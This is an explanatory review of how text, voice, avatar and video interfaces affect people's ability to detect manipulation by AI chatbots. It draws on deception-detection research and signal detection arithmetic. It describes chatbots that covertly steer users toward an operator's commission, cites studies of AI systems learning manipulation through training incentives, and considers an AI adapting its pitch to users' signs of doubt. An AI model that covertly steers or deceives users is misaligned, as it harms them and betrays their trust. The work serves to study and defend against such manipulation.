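# Text, voice, avatar and video: how the interface affects people's ability to notice manipulation by AI

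## What interaction bandwidth is, and what there is to detect

Many people type to an AI chatbot and read its replies. Others speak to an assistant that answers in a synthetic voice, or talk to an avatar, an animated or photorealistic figure whose lips and expression move with its words. The form of the interface (text, voice, avatar or video) is its modality. *Interaction bandwidth* means how many kinds of signal an interface carries, such as words, tone of voice, face and gesture, and how fast the two sides exchange them. Bandwidth is low in typed chat and high in a live video conversation. Extra bandwidth might help people notice that an AI is manipulating them, by giving them more evidence, but it might equally help the AI manipulate them.

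### One sales pitch, three interfaces

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) had people plan a week in Paris with a chatbot. The chatbot offered two real hotels near each other. Its instructions were to describe the first warmly, in two or three sentences, as "a boutique gem", and the second in exactly one plain sentence. The first hotel had the lower Google rating and the higher nightly price. Suppose also that the chatbot's operator earns a commission on the first hotel and the chatbot doesn't disclose it.

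In text, a user can see the imbalance of three sentences to one, scroll back to it later, and paste both names into a search engine. Text carries no tone of voice, so any warmth in the pitch must come from the choice of words.

When the same words are spoken, the user hears them only once and has to remember the first hotel while listening to the second. Few listeners count sentences. Owens, Gunawan and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Deceptive Design Patterns in Voice Interfaces*, point out that a screen can present far more at once than a spoken reply can, and that a voice can also influence users through volume and tone. In one of their invented scenarios, an assistant lists the benefits of a membership at normal volume, then lowers its voice for the words that would cancel it. An assistant could do the same when describing hotels. But speech may also reveal the manipulation, since a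 listener might hear the voice become less enthusiastic from one hotel to the next.

A talking face adds a smile for the first hotel and a blank look for the second. It also gives the user one more thing to judge, whether the face looks real, but that has no bearing on which hotel is better value.

### Properties that change together

The three versions differ in more than the number of signals. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, broke communication media down into eight properties in order to explain how people reach a shared understanding through each of them. Six of the eight apply to at least one of the media closest to today's AI interfaces:

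| Property | Typed chat | Telephone | Video call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two sides hear each other | no | yes | yes |
| The two sides see each other | no | no | yes |
| A message arrives about when its sender produces it | yes | yes | yes |
| Both sides can send at once | no | yes | yes |
| Turns stay in order | yes | yes | yes |
| The receiver can go back over earlier messages | yes | no | no |

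Going from typed chat to the telephone changes three rows of this table, and one of those changes is a loss, while going from the telephone to video changes only one row. A comparison of "text" with "voice" therefore compares several features at once, and bandwidth is not a single scale running from text up to video.

Four properties in the bundle seem to matter most for noticing manipulation. One is the number of cue channels, the separate streams (words, voice, face) in which a sign of manipulation could appear. Another is speed and turn-taking. Clark and Brennan observe that even a short delay in spoken conversation carries meaning, because a partner may take it as a sign that the speaker has dropped out, or as something worse. That puts pressure on a listener to answer before thinking an offer through. With an AI, the pressure probably falls mostly on the human, since software has no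 social discomfort to avoid.

Interfaces differ in whether people can reread a message, as well as in speed. Typed words stay on the screen, whereas speech, as Clark and Brennan put it, "fades quickly". Designers can solve this by showing a transcript alongside the voice, so not every voice product has this limitation.

The last property is how human the partner seems. A voice or a face would normally be expected to make it seem more human, but a partner can seem human in text too. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) hypothesizes that people who type to a chatbot can imagine whatever voice or personality suits them best. If so, a text chatbot could seem more congenial than a spoken one whose voice the user dislikes.

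Communication researchers met this problem long before chatbots. Pearson and Elliot (2015), in *Multiplicities and the Subject*, recount William Eveland's 2003 proposal to study a "mix of attributes" instead of whole media such as television or newspapers. They also complain that researchers who adopted this approach kept reverting to comparing whole media. Studies of AI interfaces are open to the same complaint. If people notice a sales pitch less often by voice than by text, the cause might be a friendlier tone, a faster exchange, words they could not reread, or a partner who seemed more like a person. These attributes can also have opposite effects. A voice might reveal manipulation through a change of tone but remove the chance to reread, and if the two effects cancelled out, the experiment would find no difference between voice and text.

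A further complication is that people say different things in different modalities. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI, and found the spoken ones wordier and more repetitive than the typed ones. Topics can also differ. *Future You* (2025) compared text, voice and avatar versions of an AI that plays the user's future self. Career, business and advice made up 52.6% of the text conversations, while the voice and avatar conversations covered a wider range of topics, with more about family and the direction of the user's life. The three versions had equivalent psychological outcomes, though. Someone who talks about family gives a manipulator different material from someone who talks about job applications, and that difference would show up in the results as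 an effect of voice.

To find out which property matters, an experimenter has to vary one and keep the others constant. To test rereading, for instance, the experimenter could play the same recording of the pitch to two groups and show only one of them a transcript on screen.

### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its aim or by getting round a person's judgement, whereas open persuasion gives reasons that the listener can weigh. Philosophers disagree about whether hiding is essential. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, hold that it is, and define manipulation as covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weak points in how they decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the standard objection that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are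 hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator has usually tried and failed to hide the strategy, so the manipulation was attempted but did not succeed.

Under the strict definition, manipulation succeeds only when its target is unaware of it, so noticing defeats manipulation by definition and no experiment could find otherwise. The broader definition also counts a guilt trip that the target sees through but gives in to, so an experiment can test whether noticing defeats manipulation.

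A second difficulty is that a human swindler means to mislead, but it is less clear what a language model means to do. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe AI manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They say a system has an incentive toward a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training, and they warn that such a system can learn to manipulate without its designers wanting it to. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) takes a legal approach, in which one can impute an intention to the AI from its designers' aims or the product's incentives. This is enough for the hotel pitch, because the operator profits when the user books the first hotel and the chatbot's wording favours that booking.

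The user can see that the chatbot favours the first hotel, but a manipulator needs to hide the commission that explains why. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, define AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that the user cannot see. In this case, the hidden objective is the operator's income.

### Machine recognition, lie detection and steering detection

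"Noticing manipulation" can mean at least three things. *Machine recognition* is noticing that a partner, voice or face is artificial. *Lie detection* is noticing that a statement is false and meant to mislead. *Steering detection* is noticing a push toward a choice or belief that serves someone else.

A person can succeed at one of these kinds of detection and fail at another. The user in the hotel case chose to open a chatbot, so machine recognition was complete from the start. Each sentence about the hotels may be true or a matter of taste, so there may be no lie to detect. But the user books the more expensive hotel without suspecting that the chatbot steered them, which is a failure of steering detection. Conversely, someone might realise that a telephone salesman is after a commission and hang up, without realising that the voice was synthetic.

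Susser and colleagues treat deception as only one kind of manipulation, because a manipulator can also work on desires, emotions and mental shortcuts without planting a false belief. Skill at spotting lies may therefore be of little use against a pitch made of true statements. Chatbots also often get facts wrong by accident, so a user who finds that a hotel's real rating is lower than the chatbot said may well assume the error was accidental and go on trusting the recommendation.

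Being able to recognise a machine matters mainly when the AI hides that it is one. When a service discloses that its assistant is an AI, users already know, and a slightly robotic voice doesn't help them judge whether the advice is honest. When an AI poses as a person, an odd pause or a badly synchronised lip could expose the lie and give the user good reason to doubt everything else it says. Experiments on spotting synthetic voices and deepfakes (audio, images or video that AI has made or altered to show people saying or doing what they did not) therefore bear directly on impostors and only weakly on disclosed assistants. A disclosed AI can still steer people. Participants in the experiment by Smith and colleagues had signed up to chat with an AI, and those who got no warnings still shifted toward its hidden aim.

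### Noticing and resisting

Resisting manipulation means not being swayed by it, whether or not one notices it. A traveller who always books the cheaper hotel resists a pitch for a more expensive one without noticing anything wrong with the pitch. Another traveller recognises the sales talk but likes the look of the hotel and books it anyway. A study that records only bookings would wrongly suggest that the first traveller noticed the manipulation and the second didn't. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that one kind of warning made people less likely to follow the chatbot's steering but no more likely to flag it.

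Whether people notice manipulation is also harder to measure than whether they make a booking. Carroll and colleagues caution that asking people whether an AI system influenced them can prompt a yes, because respondents tend to agree with what a question suggests. Questionnaires are therefore likely to overstate how often people notice. A button for flagging suspicious messages avoids the leading question, but it probably misses people who felt uneasy and did not bother to click.

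### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Even a perfect record of what people flag can mislead, because a person who flags everything will catch every manipulation. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, deals with this by using two numbers. The *hit rate* is the share of manipulative conversations that a judge flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of honest conversations that the same judge flags. From these two come a measure of *discrimination*, which is how well the judge tells manipulative cases from honest ones, and a measure of *response bias*, which is the judge's general readiness to flag:

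d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a distance on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d' of 0 means that the judge flags both kinds of conversation equally often, which is no better than guessing. A positive c means reluctance to flag and a negative c means eagerness. Truth bias, the tendency to judge messages honest whether or not they are, appears as a positive c. (Both formulas assume that the evidence in honest and manipulative conversations follows normal curves of equal width, which is a convenience and may not hold exactly.)

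A user who flags 60% of manipulative conversations and 40% of honest ones has z-values of 0.253 and −0.253, so d' is about 0.51 and c is 0. This means the user has some ability to discriminate and no bias toward flagging or not flagging. If 5% of conversations are manipulative, then out of 1,000 conversations the user flags 30 of the 50 manipulative ones and 380 of the 950 honest ones. Of those 410 flags, 30 are right, or about 7%. If half of the conversations were manipulative, as they might well be in an experiment, 60% of the same user's flags would be right.

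Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how well someone detects manipulation. This user classifies 60% of the 1,000 conversations correctly, while someone who never flags anything would classify 95% correctly and catch no manipulation.

The same arithmetic applies to software. Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which 10 of the chatbot's 28 turns followed a manipulative script. In the group that received no intervention, the classifier missed an average of 1.23 of the 10 scripted turns and raised 4.83 false alarms on the other 18. Those averages give a hit rate of 88%, a false-alarm rate of 27% and a d' of about 1.8, far better than the imaginary user. About 64% of the alerts fell on scripted turns. If only 5% of turns were manipulative and the two rates stayed the same, only about 15% of alerts would fall on manipulative turns. The script is only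 a rough guide to which turns were manipulative, because each of two human coders confirmed manipulation in only 88% of a sample of the scripted turns.

A change of interface could affect either measure. Suppose a warm voice makes the imaginary user more trusting and raises c from 0 to 1, while d' stays at 0.51. The user now flags 23% of manipulative conversations and 10.5% of honest ones. Someone who looked only at the hit rate, which fell from 60% to 23%, would conclude that the voice had made the user worse at telling manipulation from honest advice, when it had only made the user less willing to flag conversations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' main measure of noticing, the share of scripted manipulative messages that participants flagged, is also a hit rate. A low score could come from poor discrimination, reluctance to press the button, or both.

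## What theories of communication predict

Communication researchers have argued since the 1970s about what a voice or a face adds to words. Some theories concern how warmly or trustingly people respond to a partner, which would change response bias. Others concern how well people tell honest messages from dishonest ones (discrimination). Most of these theories were meant to explain communication between two people, so applying them to an AI requires an extra inference.

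### Warmth, richness and realism

Short, Williams and Christie (1976) developed social presence theory from research on teleconferencing. Walther and Burgoon (1992) define social presence as how salient the other person is in an interaction. Short, Williams and Christie argued that people pay less attention to each other when a medium has fewer channels. In *Theories of Computer-Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Relations*, Walther (2012) describes the result as less warmth and involvement. If warmth makes people more trusting, the theory predicts that users will flag a talking chatbot as manipulative less often than a typed one, whether or not it is manipulative.

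Early experiments supported the theory, but critics attributed some of the results to study design. Strangers who type to each other for a few minutes have little time to form an impression, which makes text seem colder than it is. A more human appearance also doesn't reliably increase presence. Nowak and Biocca (2003), as described by Walther, compared lifelike, cartoonish and abstract avatars and found that the abstract ones gave people the strongest sense of presence.

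Media richness theory, which Daft and Lengel developed in the 1980s to explain how managers choose media, suggests instead that a richer interface could help users notice manipulation. The theory ranks media by how many kinds of cue they carry, how quickly feedback arrives, whether people can use natural language, and how far a message can be tailored to one person. It predicts that people settle ambiguous matters more efficiently in a rich medium. A sales pitch that sounds like advice is ambiguous in this sense, so a user might clear it up faster by asking aloud "why that hotel?" and hearing the answer. But a typed chatbot already replies within seconds, in natural language, to one particular user, so a spoken chatbot is richer only because it carries more kinds of cue. Walther also considers the theory's record poor even in offices. Its first test found that managers whose stated choices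 of medium fitted the theory had better performance reviews, but didn't measure how efficiently anyone communicated.

S. Shyam Sundar described the realism heuristic in 2008 as part of a model of how people judge credibility online. People who use this mental shortcut tend to believe sound and moving pictures more readily than a written description, because sound and pictures resemble the world more closely. On this view, video should produce the strongest truth bias and text the weakest. The shortcut applies most naturally to evidence that something happened, which is why it matters for deepfakes. It is less relevant to the hotel pitch, because a realistic face giving an opinion isn't evidence about the hotel.

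### Idealised partners

Walther's hyperpersonal model, published in 1996, explains how people can come to like each other more through text than they would in person. Senders choose what to reveal and have time to edit it. Receivers make flattering guesses about the rest. People who are treated as charming also tend to act more charming, which strengthens the impression. The model implies that a text chatbot could win more trust than a spoken one.

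Two experiments on first impressions show how hard it is to compare text with speech. Epley and Kruger (2005) led interviewers to expect either an intelligent or an unintelligent partner. The expectation faded after a spoken interview but persisted after a typed one, which suggested that hearing a voice corrected the false impression. But the typed answers were transcripts of what someone had said aloud to a different interviewer. Walther, DeAndrea and Tong (2010) repeated the experiment with interviewees who typed their own answers, and interviewers rated them as more intelligent than those who spoke. People write differently when they know that nobody can hear them, so an experiment that uses identical words in text and speech misses part of the effect of text.

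Idealisation may also occur outside text. AURA Lab's *Hyperpersonal model* applies the idea to streamers, whose selective personas invite idealised attachment from viewers, and to avatars, whose simplified features let their users control the impression they make. An AI company that designs an avatar can control the impression it makes in the same way.

### Liars, believers and sales talk

Buller and Burgoon's interpersonal deception theory (1996) treats deception as an exchange in which both sides keep adjusting. In *Does Participation Affect Deception Success?*, Burgoon, Buller and Floyd distinguish deceivers' deliberate control of their information, behaviour and image from unintentional signs, which may include nervous gestures and stumbling speech. Conversation helps deceivers because doubtful listeners show their doubt, so the deceiver can see what to repair. Listeners also supply plausible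 explanations for gaps in the story, and two people who fall into a rhythm feel rapport.

Burgoon and colleagues tested how interaction affects deception by having students answer two questions truthfully and two deceptively, on subjects such as a recent mistake. Half of the students discussed the questions with a partner, and half spoke without interruption. Partners then rated qualities such as clarity, completeness and fluency on a seven-point scale. Without interruption, truthful answers averaged 5.03 and deceptive ones 4.57. In conversation, the averages were 5.27 and 5.26, so deceptive answers came across as well as truthful ones, and partners judged truthfulness less accurately. However, Brundell (2013), in *Deception and communication media*, found no evidence that interaction affected lie detection, so the advantage it gives deceivers may depend on the task. Because Burgoon and colleagues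 ran every session face to face, their result concerns the effect of taking turns, which typed chat also allows, rather than differences between media.

Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that the possibility of deceit usually doesn't cross a listener's mind. Levine set out the theory in a 2014 article, which Targow (2020) reprints in *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief*. Something has to trigger suspicion: an apparent motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or the known facts, or a warning from someone else. The listener then needs further evidence to conclude that the speaker is lying, and without it goes back to believing the speaker.

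Levine's *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* cites a study by David Clare in which fewer than 5% of participants mentioned honesty or deception when listing their thoughts, if nobody had raised the subject first. The article puts real-time lie detection close to zero under such conditions. Experiments that ask people whether a message is honest prompt them to consider deception, and so probably overstate how much they would notice in everyday life.

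Levine regards the default as sensible, because most people are honest most of the time. Park and Levine expressed this in a simple model:

accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

A trusting judge who correctly identifies 70% of truths and 40% of lies is right 55% of the time when half of the messages are lies, but 67% of the time when only one in ten is. This argument for trusting people depends on lies being rare. They may be rare among human acquaintances, but a commercial chatbot could give the same slanted answer to every user who asks about hotels.

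The persuasion knowledge model covers influence that involves no lie. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, describe how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope. Recognising a tactic changes its meaning, so that a compliment, for example, becomes a sales technique. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, distinguish literacy about common tactics from assumptions about what marketers hope to accomplish. A user might recognise gushing praise for the first hotel as a tactic without knowing about the commission.

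People who have persuasion knowledge don't always use it. *Persuasion and attitude change* summarises work by Campbell and Kirmani (2000), who found that whether people infer a persuasive motive depends on how easily it comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. A live spoken exchange takes up some of that capacity, so manipulation should be easier to notice in text. But a voice that sounds like a radio advertisement might bring the motive to mind at once.

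Surveys of fraud fit the general idea. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 2,864 people in the Netherlands, of whom 958 had met a fraud attempt and avoided it. Of those 958, 69% said they had recognised the attempt as fraud, and relying on such knowledge lowered the probability of becoming a victim by a factor of 0.43. The finding is partly circular, since people who recognise a fraud are less likely to fall for it.

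### The leakage argument

The usual reason for expecting a voice or a face to expose a deceiver goes back to Ekman and Friesen's work on nonverbal "leakage" in 1969. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Lying puts the liar under strain.
2. The strain shows in the voice and face.
3. Observers can read the signs.
4. People who hear and see a speaker therefore detect lies better than people who only read the words.

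*Nonverbal cues to deception* traces liars' strain to emotions such as fear or delight at fooling someone, to the mental effort of lying, and to the effort of trying to look honest. But many lies take little effort. According to Levine's article, a few prolific liars tell most lies, and they presumably have the most practice. According to interpersonal deception theory, early strain also fades as a conversation settles into a routine. A manipulator who makes only true statements avoids the effort of inventing anything.

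Even when liars do feel strain, its signs are unreliable. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* (Levine, 2019) calls the cues "ephemeral" because they vary with the person, the situation and the message. Honest people can show them too. *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (Levine, 2022) gives the example of an honest autistic person whose manner strikes others as deceptive. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* (Sporer and Ulatowska, 2021) reports a median effect of d = 0.10 from a review of 158 cues by DePaulo and colleagues (2003). For the median cue, then, the averages for liars and truth-tellers differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. If both groups follow normal curves of equal width, the curves overlap by about 96%.

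People in lie-detection experiments are right only about 54% of the time on average. Levine attributes this more to weak cues than to poor observers. If he is right, paying closer attention to faces wouldn't help much.

An extra channel can even make judgement worse. Suppose the words alone would give a judge a d' of 0.5, and the face is independent of the words and carries no information. A judge who ignores the face keeps a d' of 0.5, but one who gives both equal weight drops to 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, because the face adds only noise. Brundell similarly found that people caught lies more often from sound alone than from sound and video together. But when Brundell added or removed the video afterwards, success depended much more on how the speaker had recorded the message than on how the judge received it, apparently because the camera had changed how people lied. Judges were typically less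 accurate with transcripts than with the richer versions, though, so tone of voice may well carry useful information when the liar is human.

### When the deceiver is an AI

A chatbot has no heartbeat that speeds up when it lies, and it does not fear being caught. In many voice products, a language model writes the words and a separate program turns them into speech, treating misleading and honest sentences the same way. Some newer systems generate speech directly and, because they learned from human recordings, might conceivably imitate a liar's hesitation. Their developers could train them not to, and a manipulative operator would have every reason to request this.

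Synthetic voices do have flaws, such as an odd pause or a misplaced stress. Whether a flaw helps anyone detect manipulation depends on a ratio:

odds of manipulation after hearing the flaw = odds before × P(flaw | manipulative) / P(flaw | honest)

If an odd pause occurs in 30% of manipulative conversations and 30% of honest ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, so a user who put the chance of manipulation at 5% before hearing the pause should still put it at 5% afterwards. The pause is therefore not evidence of manipulation for users who already know they are talking to an AI.

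The leakage argument therefore fails at its first step for an AI, however skilled people are at reading voices. But the deliberate side of deception still applies. Levine's article describes large differences in how honest people seem, which come from a combination of 11 behaviours and impressions and have little to do with actual honesty. Unlike a human swindler, who has only one face and one voice, a developer can test many and use the most believable in every conversation.

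Extra bandwidth also gives the AI more information about the user. In *Interpersonal Deception*, Burgoon, Buller and colleagues found that people in interviews perceived suspicion when it was present. An AI that can hear a doubtful tone or see a frown could likewise change its approach, without the mental load that conversation puts on a human liar. This part of interpersonal deception theory predicts that voice and video would help a manipulative AI more than they help its user, at least if the AI can interpret such signals.

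People can still detect manipulation from the words in any modality. Levine advises people to ignore cues and demeanour, consider what someone says in context, and check whatever they can. Comparing a statement with outside facts generally works better than looking for contradictions within it, and this matters more with language models because they can easily produce a consistent story.

Sporer and Ulatowska object that Levine's scepticism about cues to deception rests on old studies, mostly of nonverbal behaviour. They cite newer meta-analyses of verbal content, which found average effects of d = 0.25 for adults' accounts and 0.40 for children's, but caution that small samples and selective publication may have inflated such figures. Researchers in this tradition look for features such as reported conversations and details of time and place, mostly in accounts of events from the speaker's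 own life. A chatbot that describes a hotel has never stayed there, so rich detail doesn't show that it is honestly recalling a visit.

Checking facts also works with AI, where it catches a false rating or an invented feature. But to recognize a one-sided pitch made of true sentences, a user has to ask what it leaves out, including who pays for the recommendation. Questioning can be very effective with people. Levine's article reports that experts who could freely question suspected cheaters judged them correctly more than 90% of the time. A chatbot may simply deny the commission, but the user can also test it in a way that isn't possible with a human suspect, by opening a new conversation, asking for the case against the hotel it recommended, and comparing the two answers.

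### For and against text

That comparison is much easier to make with the text on a screen than from memory. Sporer and Ulatowska explain that judging verbal content normally means going through a transcript or recording repeatedly, or taking notes, and they cite a recommendation that people who do it professionally train for three weeks. Few users will study a hotel recommendation so carefully, but even a quick reread can reveal that the pitch is unbalanced. Pausing before replying also frees some of the mental capacity people need to use their persuasion knowledge.

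A written record helps most after the conversation is over. Junger and colleagues recount that when Park and colleagues (2002) asked people how they had discovered a lie, 32% of the lies had come to light mainly through third parties and 18% through physical evidence. People had caught only 14.9% at the moment of telling, and they discovered 39.7% more than a week later. People can reread a saved chat a week later or send it to a friend in seconds, and a voice assistant that keeps a transcript offers the same advantage. Whether people do so is less certain, since only 5.5% of the near victims in the Dutch survey said they had contacted other people.

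Some researchers have argued that text also helps people resist persuasion. Guadagno and Cialdini (2002) proposed that without nonverbal cues, people attend to the strength of the arguments and change their minds less. Walther faults this research for using very short sessions between strangers, so its findings may not apply well to someone who has talked to the same chatbot for months.

The hyperpersonal model suggests that text could make manipulation harder to notice. A typed partner can polish every line, and no tone of voice contradicts the kindly adviser the user imagines. People who idealise a partner have little reason to reread the messages suspiciously and may not want to show them to a friend, a pattern that matters in romance scams. The written record would protect them very little because they would not be inclined to use it.

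Human deceivers lose the ability to edit when they have to speak, but an AI can compose a sentence before its synthetic voice says it, and can choose the tone as carefully as the words. Moving from text to voice therefore leaves the AI's ability to edit intact, but the user can no longer reread the conversation. An irritating voice may help the user by spoiling their idealised picture of the AI, but a developer can replace that voice. On theory alone, text with a lasting record looks better than voice for helping people notice manipulation, provided that they reread it.

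The predictions below are for a person dealing with a manipulative AI. Those based on social presence, media richness and the hyperpersonal model extend the original theories, which are about warmth, efficiency and liking and do not directly cover whether people notice manipulation.

| Theory | Text | Voice | Video or avatar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social presence | Least warmth, most willingness to flag | More warmth, fewer flags | Most warmth, fewest flags |
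| Media richness | Doubts take longest to clear up | Doubts clear up faster | Doubts clear up fastest |
| Realism heuristic | Weakest truth bias | Stronger truth bias | Strongest truth bias |
| Hyperpersonal model | Most idealisation | Less idealisation | Least, unless designers control the persona |
| Interpersonal deception | AI adapts to typed replies | AI can also adapt to tone | AI can also adapt to facial expression |
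| Truth-default | Little suspicion without a trigger; easiest to check | Little suspicion without a trigger; manner can mislead | As for voice, with a face that can also mislead |
| Persuasion knowledge | Most spare capacity to spot a tactic | Less spare capacity | Less spare capacity |
| Leakage | No vocal or facial signs | Some signs from a human liar, none reliable from an AI | Most signs from a human liar, none reliable from an AI |

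## Experiments on detecting human lies by text, sound and video

If liars show signs of strain, judges who see and hear them should catch more lies than judges who only read their words. Psychologists have tested this for decades, mostly with variations on one experiment. A researcher records volunteers telling the truth or lying about something such as a holiday or a scholarship application. Other volunteers then judge whether each statement is true or false. To compare media, the researcher shows some judges the full video and gives others silent video, audio alone or a written transcript. Half of the statements are usually lies, so judges who guess are right about 50% of the time.

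*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents, published and unpublished, in which 24,483 judges assessed 6,651 messages. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 messages from 16 strangers, and a typical message lasted 52 seconds. The judges had no training, no polygraph and no chance to check what they heard.

In Bond and DePaulo's analysis, judges correctly distinguished lies from truths about 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of truths and 47% of lies, and the average d' was 0.24, where 0 is guessing. Bond and DePaulo consider this ability meaningful because, measured against how much judges differ from one another, it is larger than about 60% of the effects social psychologists study. But it wouldn't be much use for telling whether a particular person was lying.

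Accuracy also changed little from one study to the next. The best group of judges scored 73% and the worst 31%, but nearly half of the variation between groups was due to chance, and Bond and DePaulo estimate that true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of only 4.5 percentage points. The share of statements that judges called true varied almost twice as much, by 8.1 points. Groups that caught more lies also tended to accuse more honest people. So judges in different experiments differed more in how suspicious they were than in how well they could tell lies from truths.

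### Suspicion and discrimination in different media

Fifty of the studies compared media directly. Judges did worse with silent video than with sound alone (d = −0.37), sound and picture together (d = −0.44), or a transcript (d = −0.28). Their performance did not differ significantly between transcripts, audio and audiovisual recordings. Judges seem to get most of their usable information from the words.

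Judges believed people less often when they read a transcript than when they watched the same kind of statement on video with sound (d = −0.32, based on only five comparisons). They told lies from truths about equally well in both.

Bond and DePaulo also compared media across the whole literature, including studies that used only one medium. They give the percentage of correct judgements and the percentage of statements judged true. When half of the statements are lies, those two figures determine how many lies the judges caught:

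lies caught = % correct − % judged true + 50%

Accuracy is the average of the percentages of truths accepted and lies caught, while the share judged true is the average of the percentages of truths accepted and lies accepted. Subtracting the share judged true from accuracy cancels out the truths, and adding 50 then gives the percentage of lies caught. For audiovisual recordings, this is 54.03 − 56.32 + 50, or about 48%. For audio, it is 53.01 − 58.78 + 50, or about 44%. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are Bond and DePaulo's, and the rest are calculated from them.

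| Medium | Correct | Judged true | Lies caught | Truths called lies | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent video | 50.5% | 52.2% | 48.3% | 47.3% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Audio | 53.0% | 58.8% | 44.2% | 38.2% | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Audiovisual | 54.0% | 56.3% | 47.7% | 39.7% | 0.20 | 0.16 |

On these figures, judges who watched silent video caught slightly more lies than any other group, but only because they also accused nearly half of the honest speakers. Counting only the lies caught would rank silent video first, even though its d' is close to zero.

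The derived columns are only illustrative, because the two percentages come from partly different samples. For audiovisual recordings, the accuracy figure comes from 212 groups of judges and the trust figure from 147. Bond and DePaulo also adjusted both percentages for other differences between the studies, such as whether the speakers had time to prepare. After adjustment, accuracy was almost the same for audio and audiovisual recordings (53.75% and 53.98%), but the rates at which judges believed the speaker were seven points apart (63.4% and 56.2%). Some of that gap may reflect differences that the adjustment missed, since experiments that compared the two media directly found no significant difference in trust.

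Still, in some comparisons of both kinds, changing the medium made judges more suspicious or more trusting but not noticeably better at telling lies from truths.

Bond and DePaulo suggest that silent video makes judges suspicious because the popular image of a liar is mostly visual: someone who fidgets and looks away. Without words to consider, judges have little else to go on. Honest people can fit this image too, particularly when they badly want to be believed. In silent video, judges called speakers truthful 54% of the time when the speakers had no special reason to succeed, but only 47% of the time when they did. With sound alone, motivation made no significant difference.

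Judges who could see only a speaker's face detected lies no better than chance, and neither did those who could see only the body. The results only partly support the realism heuristic, which predicts that moving pictures make people more trusting. Judges trusted audiovisual recordings more than transcripts, but they trusted silent video least.

### Later experiments disagree about the best medium

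Burgoon, Blair and Strom (2008), in *Cognitive biases and nonverbal cue availability in detecting deception*, had judges assess people questioned about a mock theft. Judges were most accurate with sound alone and least accurate with silent video. Seeing the speaker led them to mistake more lies for truths and more truths for lies. These results suggest that seeing a face makes judges less accurate by giving them ambiguous behaviour to misread.

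Joey George, an information systems researcher, has run a series of experiments with co-authors that partly contradict this. For *The Effects of Communication Media and Culture on Deception Detection Accuracy* (2018), George, Gupta and colleagues recorded students in the United States, Spain and India. Each student was encouraged to embellish a scholarship application, then defended it in an interview. The researchers counted as false anything in the application that was missing from the student's résumé. They cut the interviews into 32 snippets per country, half honest and half dishonest, and divided each set equally among text, audio, silent video and full video. George reports in the LSE Business Review that judges did worst with silent video and about equally well with the other three, which agrees with Bond and DePaulo. American judges were better at catching lies by foreigners than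 by other Americans.

A later study using the same method produced a different result. George and Robb (2021), in *Comparing Australians’ and Americans’ Abilities to Detect Deception across Cultures*, found that 54 students correctly judged 60% of snippets in full video, 54% in silent video, 53% in audio and 47% in text. Only the difference between full video and text was statistically reliable. George and Luo (2019), in *The Effects of Media Differences and Expertise on Deception Detection Accuracy*, likewise found that people detected deception better with full video than with audio. Human resources professionals, who interview people for a living, did no better than students.

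A weakness of this method is that each medium had its own small set of snippets, with different speakers. George and Robb's experiment used eight snippets per set. If the text set happened to include a few unusually plausible liars, text would look like a bad medium for catching lies. *Culture, Media, and Deception Detection* (George, 2013) reported preliminary results in which the effect of the medium changed with the set of recordings, as one would expect if the particular speakers mattered a good deal. At the time, George described evidence of a direct effect of media as "largely missing".

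Another experiment in the series may explain why an extra channel adds so little. In *Towards a Greater Understanding of the Use of Nonverbal Cues to Deception*, George, Mills and colleagues (2023) played interviews in Spanish and Hindi to 132 judges in New Zealand and Jamaica who understood neither language and so could go only by the manner of speaking. Judges who had only sound relied on the voice, while those who also had picture relied mostly on a few visible signs, such as averted eyes, and paid less attention to vocal pitch, which the researchers consider a better clue. Yet the judges' success did not depend on which cues were available.

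If the voice were very informative, ignoring it should have made these judges less accurate. It may carry too little information for the difference to show. *Lessons From Pinocchio* supports this reading with simulations indicating that selective publication and small studies may have greatly inflated the reported strength of many cues to deception.

One objection to all of this work is that the lies don't matter much to the people telling them. *Video killed the radio star?* (Evanoff, Porter and Black, 2014) avoided this problem by using 20 televised pleas for the return of a missing relative, ten of them from people who had killed that relative. It presented the pleas to 231 Canadian undergraduates as text, audio, silent video or full video. Overall accuracy was 52.5% and did not differ significantly by medium.

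Students who read transcripts were more trusting, judging 11.8 of the 20 speakers honest, compared with about ten in each of the other groups. As a result, they recognised more of the honest pleas but caught only 45% of the deceptive ones, compared with 51% for students who watched the full video. Again, the medium changed how suspicious people were without clearly changing how well they told lies from truth. Bond and DePaulo, however, found the opposite effect on suspicion, with transcripts less believable than audiovisual recordings.

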